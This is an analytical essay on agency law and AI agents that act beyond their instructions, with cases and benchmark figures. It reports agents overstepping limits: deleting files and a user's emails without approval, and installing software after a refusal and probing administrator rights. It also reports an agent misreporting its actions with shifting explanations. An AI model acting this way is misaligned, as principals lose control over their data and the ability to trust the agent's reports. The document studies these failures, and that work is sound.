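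In March the owner writes, "Buy the gray mare after all." This is a countermand, an instruction that cancels or reverses an earlier one, and the manager may buy the mare as soon as the message arrives. By June the owner remembers saying "Buy nothing at all" and is angry about a saddle that the manager bought in May. The manager had authority to buy the saddle in May, and the owner's later memory can't change that. But the manager now knows that the owner wants no purchases, so buying another saddle would be unauthorized.

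DeMott's approach gives an agent some room to decide what the principal would really want, which can be dangerous. DeMott discusses whether a human agent may disregard a known preference that the agent considers misguided, if it doesn't affect the principal's economic interests. An AI agent allowed to do this might decide that the user doesn't really want to read 2,400 file names. It seems safer to let an AI agent infer extra limits from the principal's purpose than extra permissions.

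### Approval after the event

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then has the same effects as if the agent had been authorized. If the riding school's manager had bought a horse against instructions, and the owner, knowing this, entered the horse in a competition, the owner would probably have ratified the purchase.

Under the *Restatement*, a ratification doesn't bind a principal who doesn't know the important facts, and nobody can ratify only the convenient part of a single transaction. In the file case, the principal would ratify the deletion by looking through the names of the deleted files and writing, "No harm done, leave them deleted." Replying "Great" to a message that said only "Cleanup complete" wouldn't ratify it, because the principal wouldn't know that the agent had deleted 2,100 files they had never seen.

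Silence can sometimes count as approval. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), agents had a document that someone could reasonably read as letting them make provisional contracts, which would bind the principals unless the principals gave notice that they wouldn't perform. If the other side had relied on that reading and the principals hadn't objected within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that the principals had agreed.

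The principal in the file case objected the same day. Even if the agent had written on day 10, "I'll delete the rest on Friday unless you object," silence would have been weaker evidence than in Spicer, because the principal had asked to see a list and nothing in their instructions suggested that silence would count as approval.

### Ambiguous orders, and when to ask

If an order can have two meanings and the agent honestly acts on one of them, the principal can't disown the act by saying that he meant the other. The usual authority for this is *Ireland v. Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. A Liverpool merchant wrote to agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could get only about 400 tons within his price limit, and they shipped that. The merchant refused it, but the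 House of Lords found for the agents.

This rule seems to be the agent's best defense, since "Fine, carry on" can also have two meanings, but Kolt notes that an agent may have a duty to ask the principal for clarification. In European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank (1983), the English Court of Appeal thought that an agent who can see that an order is ambiguous may well have to ask what it means, especially with modern communications. A letter from Mauritius took weeks to reach Liverpool, and the price of sugar could change in the meantime. The agent in the file case could have asked in the same chat window, and the files could have waited a few more hours because they had already been on the drive for over two years.

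In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe a case where asking was harder. At 3 p.m. an employer hands an assistant a document that has to reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, says it's urgent, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, because the job was urgent, the employer set no price limit, and FedEx is a common choice.

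The agent in the file case had none of these excuses. It had no deadline and, as far as the log shows, no reason to think the principal was unavailable. A wrong guess would also have done much more harm than a $75 mistake.

### One answer for day 15, another for the next batch

The agent's authority depends on what it could reasonably understand on day 15, so nothing the principal remembered afterwards can take it away. The memory may still be useful if it leads someone to a message that everyone had overlooked, such as a request on day 8 for "the other lists too". But the limit on the agent's authority then comes from the message, because the agent had received it.

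This rule also protects people who do as they're told. A principal has to reimburse a human agent for authorized expenses, so the employer in the delivery example would owe the assistant $150 if the assistant had paid. If the employer could cancel the authority a week later by sincerely remembering a $100 limit, the assistant would lose money for following the instructions as given.

The principal decides what happens next. A principal doesn't need a reason to restrict an agent, so "I want to see every list" is a valid instruction even if the principal gives it because of an agreement that never existed.

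Philipp v Barclays (2023), an English banking case, shows that an instruction based on a false belief is still an instruction. Fraudsters had tricked a customer into telling her bank to send her savings abroad. The UK Supreme Court explained that a bank's duty to make inquiries exists to prevent payments the customer hasn't authorized, so it didn't apply when the customer had unequivocally told the bank to pay. The case concerned the bank's liability, so it doesn't imply that a good agent should keep quiet about a mistake it can see. Obeying the customer also did her serious harm, whereas showing the principal more lists would only take some time.

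An agent that notices the principal has misremembered an instruction should say so, because the *Restatement* includes a duty to make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts they would want. The agent could write, "On day 1 you asked to see 'the list', and I can't find a message asking for every list. I'll show you every list from now on." The principal may then decide that one list was enough. But the agent should follow the principal's current instruction without waiting for them to agree about what they said earlier.

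Some instructions depend on what the principal remembers. If the principal writes, "Do the rest the way we agreed," the agent can't know what to do until it knows which agreement the principal has in mind. If the principal remembers the agreement wrongly, the instruction is unclear, and the agent has to ask.

The four histories from the beginning of the file case show how the two answers can differ. The log is the same in each, and again there is no covering message.

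| Wanted on day 1 and meant on day 6 | Wants now | Did the agent have authority on day 15? | What the agent should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| To approve every file; "carry on" meant these 300 | To approve every file | Probably not | Show a list and wait before each deletion |
| To test the agent once; "carry on" meant the whole job | To approve every file | Probably not, though it did what the principal then wanted | Show a list and wait before each deletion |
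| To approve every file; "carry on" meant these 300 | To have the job finished, with no more lists | Probably not, unless the principal ratifies the deletions | Finish without lists, once the principal has said so |
| To approve every file; "carry on" meant these 300 | To keep every remaining file | Probably not | Delete nothing more |

The answer about day 15 is much the same in every row because the agent had the same messages each time. With the "sample" message, the answer would have been yes in every row, and the last column wouldn't change.

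### Convenient memories

A principal might remember their instructions in whatever way suits them. Suppose an agent with authority to buy equipment orders a $900 storage drive on Monday. On Wednesday the price falls, and the principal claims to remember setting a $500 limit.

The principal gains little from this, because whether the agent had authority for Monday's order depends on what it had been told by then. The principal can only set a $500 limit for the next order, which they could have done anyway. Desai and Riedl explain that if a rule always favored principals, principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents had made and disown the others, and nobody would be able to rely on an agent.

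A dishonest principal could still lie about what they meant by an ambiguous phrase, but this wouldn't achieve much either, since a meaning that the agent had no reason to suspect doesn't limit its authority. But a company that supplies an agent shouldn't be the only judge of what was reasonable, because it would usually prefer a broad reading of "carry on".

### Other people who relied on the record

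Suppose on day 15 the agent also moved the principal to a smaller storage plan, since the drive now held less. The storage company had dealt with the agent for months and had no reason to doubt its authority. If the principal now says the agent had none, the company could reply that the agent appeared to have it.

Under a separate legal rule called apparent authority, an outsider can hold the principal to a deal if the outsider reasonably believed that the agent had authority and the belief came from something the principal said or did. *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), an article on English banking law, reports a recent Court of Appeal decision that outsiders need to make inquiries only if they have reason to believe that the agent is acting without authority.

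So the storage company may be able to hold the principal to the smaller plan, however the principal and the agent settle their disagreement. The principal's present wishes can stop the agent from making further deals, but can't take away rights that other people already have. The principal should also tell the company about the change, because ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as the outsider can reasonably believe the agent still has authority.

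Colleagues who use the shared drive may also have authority to instruct the agent. If a team set up the agent together, the *Restatement* calls its members coprincipals, and a colleague's "Keep the old drafts" is as much an instruction as the principal's "Delete the rest". The agent shouldn't simply follow whichever message is newer. Kolt mentions getting everyone's consent as one way to handle such conflicts. This is quite practical for the half-dozen people on a shared drive, though it would be hopeless for a system with millions of users.

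### Instructions meant to bind a later self

People sometimes give an instruction because they expect to want something different later. A gambler might ask a bank to block betting payments for a month, even if they ask to lift the block sooner. An advance directive states which medical treatments a person would accept if they became unable to decide. Neither instruction would be much use if a person's present wishes always overrode their earlier ones.

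The *Restatement* allows a few such arrangements. An agent's authority over a decision normally ends once the agent has notice that the principal has permanently lost the capacity to make that decision. But a written document can let the authority continue, or make it begin at that point. A principal also can't usually revoke a power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell property if the borrower doesn't repay, because that power protects someone else.

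Neither exception covers a principal who can still decide and has only forgotten something or changed their mind. An advance directive applies when the person can't give a new instruction, but this principal gave one on day 15.

The gambler is a harder case, because they can still decide but asked in advance not to be obeyed. Under the ordinary rule, the later instruction would override the earlier one and defeat its purpose. A reasonable compromise is to let the earlier instruction set conditions for changing it, but not prevent the principal from changing it. For example, a principal could write on day 1, "If I ever tell you to skip the list, wait a day and ask me again." If the principal later said "Just delete them", the agent would wait a day, ask again, and follow the answer.

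This works much better for instructions that make an agent more cautious. "Keep deleting even if I tell you to stop" would leave the principal no way to correct a mistake, including a mistake in that instruction, so the agent should still stop when told to.

### An agent with nothing to lose

A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay damages, so it seems fair to protect one who read an unclear instruction reasonably. An AI agent pays no damages and can ask for clarification in seconds, so someone could argue that it deserves no benefit of the doubt and should treat every unclear instruction as a refusal.

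Clause (2) already accounts for how easy it is to ask, because a reasonable person in the agent's position would consider it. Courts applying Ireland v Livingston will therefore find authority less often for an AI agent than for a merchant in Mauritius. The finding matters to the people around the agent rather than to the agent itself. The principal has a better complaint against the company that supplied the agent if the agent lacked authority, although Desai and Riedl note that software companies' terms of service usually disclaim perfect operation.

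If every unclear instruction counted as a refusal, principals would have little reason to write clearly, and companies would have good reason to build agents that ask about everything. Answering a question takes the principal's time even when asking it takes the agent no effort, and Kolt warns that too much clarification can make delegating less valuable.

### How well agency law fits AI agents

Kolt thinks that agency law describes the problem well. Instructions to an AI agent are inevitably incomplete, so the scope of its authority has to be worked out continually, by interpreting the instructions and interacting with the principal. Training agents to be uncertain about what their principals want can help, because uncertain agents are more likely to ask.

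Kolt thinks the law is less effective at controlling AI agents than human ones. The threat of losing money doesn't deter an agent that has none, and programming it to care about its own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Human agents often cause harm because they are disloyal, while AI agents often cause it because they aren't competent enough. Incompetence seems to be the cause in the file case, since the agent had nothing to gain from deleting the files.

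Desai and Riedl are more skeptical about applying agency law to software. They treat that law as a specification of "harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look for technical ways to meet it. Software can't consent to act for someone the way a human agent can. They also worry that companies will use the language of agency to avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried something similar when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

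Their main technical remedy is the API, through which one program sends requests to another. The shared drive's software could block any deletion not on a list the principal had approved. This would have prevented the 2,100 deletions, however the agent interpreted "carry on". But if the principal could also switch the check off by message, someone would still have to decide whether "Fine, carry on" had done so.

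They also suggest that agents explain themselves before any irreversible action. An explanation such as "You approved the first list, so I'm about to delete the other 2,100 files without showing you another" would have exposed the misunderstanding in time. Desai and Riedl caution that an agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. That would hardly matter here, because the principal only needed to know what the agent was about to do.

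A rule that an agent must ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, was supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. Desai and Riedl cite a *Washington Post* reporter who learned from a credit card notification that it had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking.

All of this assumes that the agent has one principal, or at least that everyone knows who its principals are. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that this assumption fails because the user and the companies that train, host and build on a model all shape what the agent does. In its published rules from February 2025, OpenAI ranked the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's. Desai and Riedl conclude that an agent following a company's instructions against its user's interests would legally be the company's agent.

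The principal in the file case should therefore find out whether anyone else gave the agent instructions. The company that supplied it might have told it to finish cleanup jobs without asking for approval more than once. The agent could then have understood "carry on" correctly and still deleted the files, because it was following an instruction the principal had never seen.

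## Act or ask while the question is open, then record the answer

An agent can't search its whole log, interview the principal and apply agency law every time a message is ambiguous. On the morning of day 15, the agent had 2,100 files ready to delete and a "carry on" instruction that might not cover them. It needed a quick way to decide whether to ask first.

### When to ask

A simple rule is to ask when

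p × L > c

where p is the chance that the principal doesn't want the action, L is the loss if they don't, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose there was a 10% chance that the principal didn't want the files deleted before anyone looked at them, and that recreating lost work would take 40 hours. The expected loss was 0.10 × 40 = 4 hours. Answering a question would have taken the principal about 15 minutes, so the agent should have asked.

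If the agent instead moved the files to a folder from which the principal could restore them, a mistake might waste only an hour. The expected loss would then be 6 minutes, less than the 15 minutes it takes to answer, so the agent could go ahead. It would still have to ask before emptying the folder, because a mistake at that point would again mean a 40-hour loss.

The two sides of the rule are equal when p = c/L, which is 0.25/40, or about 0.6%, for permanent deletion and 25% for the recoverable folder. An agent about to delete files permanently therefore doesn't need a good estimate of p, because it should ask unless it is more than about 99.4% sure.

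The rule applies only when there is real doubt. Once the principal has written "I want to see every list", the agent has nothing left to estimate. It shouldn't move files to a recoverable folder on the grounds that moving them isn't deleting them.

Researchers call the expected benefit of an answer the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1956 and 1966. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh that benefit against the effort of answering in four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. Their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea behind the recoverable folder. Under its method, asking first often had no advantage over acting and then being corrected in a question-answering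 task that let users correct the assistant.

But a correction depends on someone noticing the mistake. If the folder empties automatically after 30 days and nobody needs the missing spreadsheet until the annual accounts, the loss is 40 hours again.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula covers a single question. If the agent asked about each of the 2,100 files, at 15 minutes a time, the principal would spend 525 hours avoiding an expected loss of 4 hours. Asking about seven lists of 300 files would take an hour and 45 minutes, which is still worthwhile. It might be better to ask once whether the principal wants a list before each batch, since the answer would apply to every batch.

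How much a question disrupts someone also depends on when it arrives and what else they are doing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites earlier research that measured how long people take to recover from badly timed interruptions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers cases where one person has to attend to several tasks. An agent can leave the person free to help with other tasks by looking for the missing information itself, and if it does ask, it can keep working while it waits. In the file case, the agent could have searched the log for earlier requests about lists, then asked, and prepared the next list while waiting for an answer.

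People also approve things without reading them. If the principal checked only one list in ten before approving it, asking would prevent a tenth of the expected loss, or 24 minutes. An unread approval still leaves a message in the log that looks like consent. The agent can make reading more likely by putting the dozen doubtful files at the top instead of listing all 2,100 names in alphabetical order.

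The wording of the question matters too. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models that aren't specifically trained to reduce uncertainty tend to ask safe, generic questions that get them little information. "Shall I continue?" would probably have produced another "carry on". A more specific question, such as "You've seen 300 of the 2,400 files. Do you want to see the rest before I delete them?", would have been much harder to misunderstand.

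The biggest problem is that the agent has to estimate p itself. An agent that thinks "carry on" obviously covers the whole job will set p close to zero, so it will never ask if it follows the rule.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep when no technical barrier stops them. They collected 44 documented cases from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case, they wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions fell outside the instruction. They turned these cases into 44 tasks and added 242 variations that changed the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure.

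They sorted the sources of pressure into 14 triggers. Five come from the principal's own instructions or settings, such as a phrase with two plausible readings or an expired instruction that still seems to apply. The other nine come from the agent's surroundings. One is having so much material that the agent loses track of an early limit, and two are malicious messages from a third party.

Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and program. The table combines the paper's counts for each model.

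| Model | Overstepped, all runs | Asked the user before finishing | Overstepped when it asked | Overstepped when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 43.2% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 45.6% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 21.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 30.0% | 18.4% | 25.9% |
| All four | 19.2% | 31.8% | 14.0% | 21.6% |

Because every task contains something that tempts the agent to overstep, the one-in-five rate isn't an estimate for everyday work. The judges counted only the forbidden actions specified in advance and could have missed others. No run lasted much more than five minutes, so the benchmark can't show what happens over two weeks.

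Asking was the factor most clearly associated with staying within the instructions. After adjusting for the model, program, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agent asked before finishing. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, since agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to spot. The simulated user also always replied, knew exactly what they wanted and refused every forbidden action the agent proposed, whereas a real principal might approve one without checking.

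Agents also tended to ask too late. In 313 runs, the agent both took a forbidden action and asked the user at least one question. In 214 of these (68.4%), every question came after the first forbidden action.

Overall, the agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when a malicious message pushed them to (17.6%), so protection against attackers wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

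The most worrying result for the ask-or-act rule is that agents were not clearly more careful overall when a mistake could do real damage, as the rule requires. In 91 matched pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action caused direct harm and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only model that was clearly more careful when harm was possible. It seems safer for the principal, or the company that supplies the agent, to decide in advance which actions always require a question than to let the agent decide each time.

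Zhang and colleagues also object to judging an agent only by the damage it does. In their opening example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and it archives and deletes some of them itself. She loses nothing important, but she no longer controls what happens to her inbox. The rule can allow for this if L includes the loss of control. In the file case, with a recoverable folder and a 10% chance of a mistake, asking is worthwhile when L exceeds 2.5 hours. Restoring the files takes one hour, so the agent should ask if the principal would mind being bypassed more than losing another hour and a half.

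### Writing down what was settled

Once the principal and the agent have agreed on what happens next, they need a record that neither will have to reconstruct from memory or a summary. The agent should draft it, because a draft shows how the agent understood the conversation. The principal then corrects it. For the file case, it might look like this:

| Part | The agent's draft | The principal's correction |
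|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Free up space on the shared drive | Add "without losing anything a colleague still needs" |
| Standing condition | Show a list of every file in a batch before deleting it | Add "and wait until I approve that batch by number" |
| Exceptions | None | The "Old exports" folder doesn't need a list |
| How the condition ends | The principal writes "no more lists" | No change |
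| Review date | Day 45 | Day 30 |
| The 2,100 deletions | The principal has not approved them | No change |

The purpose helps the agent with situations nobody thought of. The condition now specifies what counts as approval, so "carry on" can't satisfy it by accident. The last row keeps anyone from later reading the new arrangement as forgiveness for what happened on day 15.

The corrected text becomes version 2, dated day 15, and the messages from days 1 and 6 are kept as version 1. If version 2 replaced them, nobody could later check what authority the agent had when it deleted the files. The record should be stored where both sides can read it and where the software will keep it out of the summaries. The agent shouldn't be able to change it alone.

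The review date guards against instructions that stay in force after the reason for them has gone, like the expired instructions in the benchmark. If the principal misses the review, the condition should stay in force, but it is usually safer to let a permission expire. If the exception for "Old exports" ended on day 30 and nobody renewed it, the worst result would be an unnecessary list.

### Read-back and written confirmation

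Pilots and surgical teams use a shorter version of this procedure, called a read-back. A pilot repeats an air traffic controller's instruction, and the controller listens for mistakes. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* reports a survey of 92 hospital staff. The doctors and nurses mostly agreed that read-backs significantly reduce spoken errors and improve safety. They also saw lack of time as a major barrier, and many found it hard to decide which messages needed a read-back. The survey measured staff's beliefs rather than the number of errors caught, so it is weak evidence that read-backs work.

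Even a perfect read-back mainly catches misheard words. If the agent had replied, "You said, 'Fine, carry on'", the principal would have agreed and the misunderstanding would have remained. The agent has to restate in different words what it is going to do, as Desai and Riedl recommend before irreversible actions. To save time, it could do this only before those actions and when an instruction adds or removes a condition.

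The principal might not answer the restatement. American sales law has a rule for a similar situation between merchants. Some sales contracts are unenforceable without a signed document, so a buyer or seller could escape a deal made by phone. Under section 2-201(2) of the Uniform Commercial Code, reprinted in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-201*, one merchant can send the other a written confirmation within a reasonable time. If the recipient has reason to know its contents and doesn't object in writing within ten days, the recipient can't use the lack of a signed document to escape the deal.

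But silence doesn't prove that the confirmation is right. PastPaperHero's *Bazak Int'l Corp. v. Mast Indus., Inc., 73 N.Y.2d 113 (1989)* describes a New York case in which the seller had not signed the buyer's purchase orders. The court held that the orders could count as confirmations, so the buyer should have had a chance to make its case, but it still had to prove that the two sides had made an oral contract.

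An unanswered restatement from an agent deserves even less weight. The merchants' rule depends on both sides being in business and knowing to check their mail, while a principal may have hired an agent so that they don't have to read messages. The agent could reasonably treat silence as consent to add a precaution, but not to drop an existing one.

### Signed mandates for payments

Companies have gone further in payments than in any other area to turn a user's instruction into a formal record. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that an agent can prove to a shop and a payment company that it has permission to buy something. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, which announced the donation in April 2026.

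AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate, which are digitally signed records that reveal any later change. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user is present, they see the finished order and approve it directly. If they are away, the process has more steps:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants, and the user confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* makes this step compulsory.
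2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the user the limits on the purchase. Once approved, these limits become "open" mandates, tied to that agent's digital key.
3. The agent finds a suitable purchase, and the merchant signs the exact order.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order. A hash, a short code calculated from the order's contents, ties them to it.
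5. The merchant checks the order against the limits in the checkout mandate, and the payment companies check the payment mandate. These checks also have to run in ordinary code.
6. The merchant and the payment processor return receipts showing whether they accepted the mandates.

The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. To stop an agent from buying several things with one permission, it also bars the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. (Articles about the first version of AP2 refer to "Intent" and "Cart" mandates instead, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) does.)

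An AP2 mandate preserves exact limits much better than a chat message does. But the agent still has to turn what the user wants into those limits, and the specification doesn't cover how. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but "close" could mean the third row or the thirtieth. If the agent translates it as "any seat in the front half" and the user approves without thinking about it, a ticket in row 30 complies with the mandate.

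In a dispute, investigators recalculate the hashes and check that the mandates and receipts match. If they match, the records can serve as evidence of what the user and the companies saw. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests that a card network could compare the signed mandate with the disputed purchase. The specification does not cover how to resolve the dispute or how long anyone must keep the evidence.

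In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026), Aashis Luitel criticizes this gap using the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel proposes giving the task a reference that every company would record, and keeping the user's original request beside the structured limits so that investigators can find errors made in turning the request into limits. AP2 supplies some of this evidence but, as Luitel points out, doesn't decide who bears the loss.

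American payment law only partly fills this gap. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that when a consumer gives an agent payment credentials, the rules on electronic transfers presume that the consumer authorized the agent's payments, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The consumer may therefore have little claim against the bank. Goodwin sees more risk in disputes between users and the platforms that make payments for them. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney argued at a conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, though this is not settled law.

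A shared drive could also block deletions that lack a signed mandate, but the result would depend on what the principal had signed. If the principal had signed a general permission to delete "all duplicates older than two years", the drive's software would have let the agent delete all 2,400 files. On day 15, the principal might still remember that no file was supposed to be deleted unseen. The signature would show which permission was on the screen, but not whether the principal had read it carefully or who should pay to recreate the lost work.

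## Disputes over agents' actions, worked through from the records

Few people sign a mandate before giving an agent a job. In most disputes, the only evidence is screenshots, chat logs and accounts written afterwards, and parts of the record are usually missing.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on.

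Her timestamped screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands throughout. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, presents lines such as "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it" as the agent's replies to her. According to Willison's description of the screenshot, they were comments inside the agent's commands, so they don't show that it had read her messages and decided to ignore them. The software may have held her messages back until the agent finished what it was doing. Yue had never approved any deletions. If she had approved them and then changed her mind, such a delay would matter, because revoking authority requires notice.

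Yue seems to have remembered the instruction well, though she worded it differently each time. She gave it as "confirm before acting" in her first post and as "I asked you to not action on anything until I approve" when she confronted the agent. The longer version that Willison reproduces is probably closest to the original message. Landymore changed "acting" to "action" when quoting her post, even though the post was public. Someone who searched the log for "confirm before acting" might find nothing and wrongly conclude that Yue had never given the instruction.

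The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's reply when Yue asked if it remembered the instruction: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence that the agent had the instruction while it was deleting emails, because her question repeated the rule. An agent that had lost the original message could have given the same answer. Yue's agent also told her it had saved a new rule to its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval and only then act. She could check whether it had saved the rule, but not whether it would keep its promise that "It won't happen again."

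Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. If so, the agent didn't remember the instruction when it acted, whatever it told her later. Her explanation is plausible because the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and the laboratory repeat of the case showed that compaction can cause this behavior. However, the repeat doesn't prove that compaction caused it here.

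There are at least two other possible explanations. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected a leftover instruction to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed one, and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet". TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox. TechCrunch couldn't independently verify what had happened to the real inbox.

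Choosing between these explanations would require the summary the agent was using when it deleted the first email, and none of these reports includes it. But if Yue's account of her instruction is right, the agent had no authority to delete anything, whichever explanation is correct. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", which may be a fair description of trusting the agent with her real inbox, but it doesn't mean she had given the agent permission to delete emails.

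### "Continué" in a university lab

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a dispute with much better records. A lab at the University of Cincinnati used six AI agents in its research. The main agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could execute any command on the lab's computer. Another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The principal was the head of the lab, whom the paper calls the principal investigator.

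| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 hours before | The investigator shares information about a software tool. The main agent recommends "immediate installation", the reviewing agent objects, and the investigator decides against it. The reviewing agent tells the main agent to "stand down", and the main agent acknowledges the message. |
| Start | The investigator has forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, and asks, "Any insights from today?" The main agent presents the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. |
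| 2 minutes | The investigator writes "continué". The agent replies, "with your approval, I will proceed to install", and starts installing in the same turn. |
| 3 to 12 minutes | The agent installs 107 components, overwrites the registry of its existing ones, installs a package for the whole computer, and tries a command that needs administrator rights. The computer blocks that command. |
| 12 minutes | The investigator asks, "Wait, what are you installing?" and then writes "Stop". The agent stops. |
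| 18 hours | The reviewing agent finds the package during a routine check and removes it. |
| Days later | A full review finds the 107 components and the damaged registry. |

The numbers in the record are consistent. After the incident, the folder for these components held 124 directories, the 17 original ones plus 107 new ones. The routine check missed most of the damage because it covered installed packages but not folders or the registry. A principal who relied on that check would have thought the agent had installed only one package.

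The investigator says that "continué" meant "keep talking", and Cuadros and Maiga report that it was habitually used that way in the chats. But they accept that the word was ambiguous here, because the agent had just presented the tool as a solution. With the accent, *continué* is Spanish for "I continued", so reading it literally doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Cuadros built and operated the system and took part in the incident, so the paper isn't a neutral judgment of what the word meant.

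The agent had no authority, even if "continué" could mean approval. It had received a specific refusal six hours earlier, and one vague word was a poor reason to think the investigator had changed their mind. It could also have asked first. Its reply looks like a request for approval, but the agent didn't wait for an answer. Agents in the authorization benchmark similarly often asked only after they had overstepped. Permission to install one tool also wouldn't have covered trying to use administrator rights.

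The agent's best defense is that its standing instructions conflicted. It was supposed to "ask first" about "anything you're uncertain about", but also to "Be resourceful before asking. Try to figure it out." Neither of these instructions had priority over the other, and nothing in the standing instructions covered software installation. The conflict helps explain what happened, but a general encouragement to be resourceful is hardly permission to do something the principal has just refused.

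Cuadros and Maiga based their timeline on the system's logs, the command history, the messages between agents and the configuration files. They treated a later debrief with the main agent only as that agent's account. This was wise, because the agent explained itself in three different ways. When the investigator stopped it, it said it had misread "continue" as authorization. It then told the reviewing agent, without being asked, that "the process failed because a necessary dependency is not installed", as though the only problem was an unfinished installation. In the debrief, it described a breach of policy and said it had thought the tool was so beneficial that "it surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order".

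Cuadros and Maiga call the failure a "directive weighting error", meaning that a general encouragement to act outweighed a specific refusal. They suggest the forwarded thread made this more likely, but they don't claim to have proved it. The agent had wanted the tool before it saw the thread, and one incident isn't enough to separate the two influences.

The logs also don't show whether the agent considered the refusal. Its acknowledgment proves that it received the message, but the message may no longer have influenced it six hours later. The debrief is the most direct evidence that the agent considered the refusal and set it aside, but Cuadros and Maiga trust it less than any other evidence. They recommend turning a refusal into a rule that software enforces, which would work whether or not the agent considered the refusal.

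### Cases that favor the agent

Published cases in which a log proves a principal wrong about an instruction seem to be rare. Rowe (2026) describes one that comes fairly close. Rowe asked Claude to export a slide deck as a PDF and save it in the same folder as the source file. The folder already held a PDF with the same name, and the new file overwrote it. Rowe had no backup. Claude had asked for permission to create the file, and Rowe had approved without noticing that the names were the same.

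Afterwards Claude apologized, accepted responsibility and explained what it should have done. Rowe disagreed, saying, "The model took the blame. But it was my mistake." Anyone who read only the apology would probably blame the agent, but the instruction and the approval both support the agent.

Rowe may be a little too generous, though. He approved a new file, but it isn't clear that he also approved the loss of an old one. Similarly, the photographer's manager had authority to deposit checks but not to give up claims. A careful assistant would have looked in the folder first, and Rowe has since told Claude to get explicit confirmation before overwriting anything. In his post, he calls the instruction "clear" in one paragraph and "ambiguous" in another. Both are reasonable, since the instruction specified where to put the file but not what to do if the name was taken.

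Also, an approval in the log supports the agent's account only if the principal wrote it, and in Dwyer's case the agent had written it.

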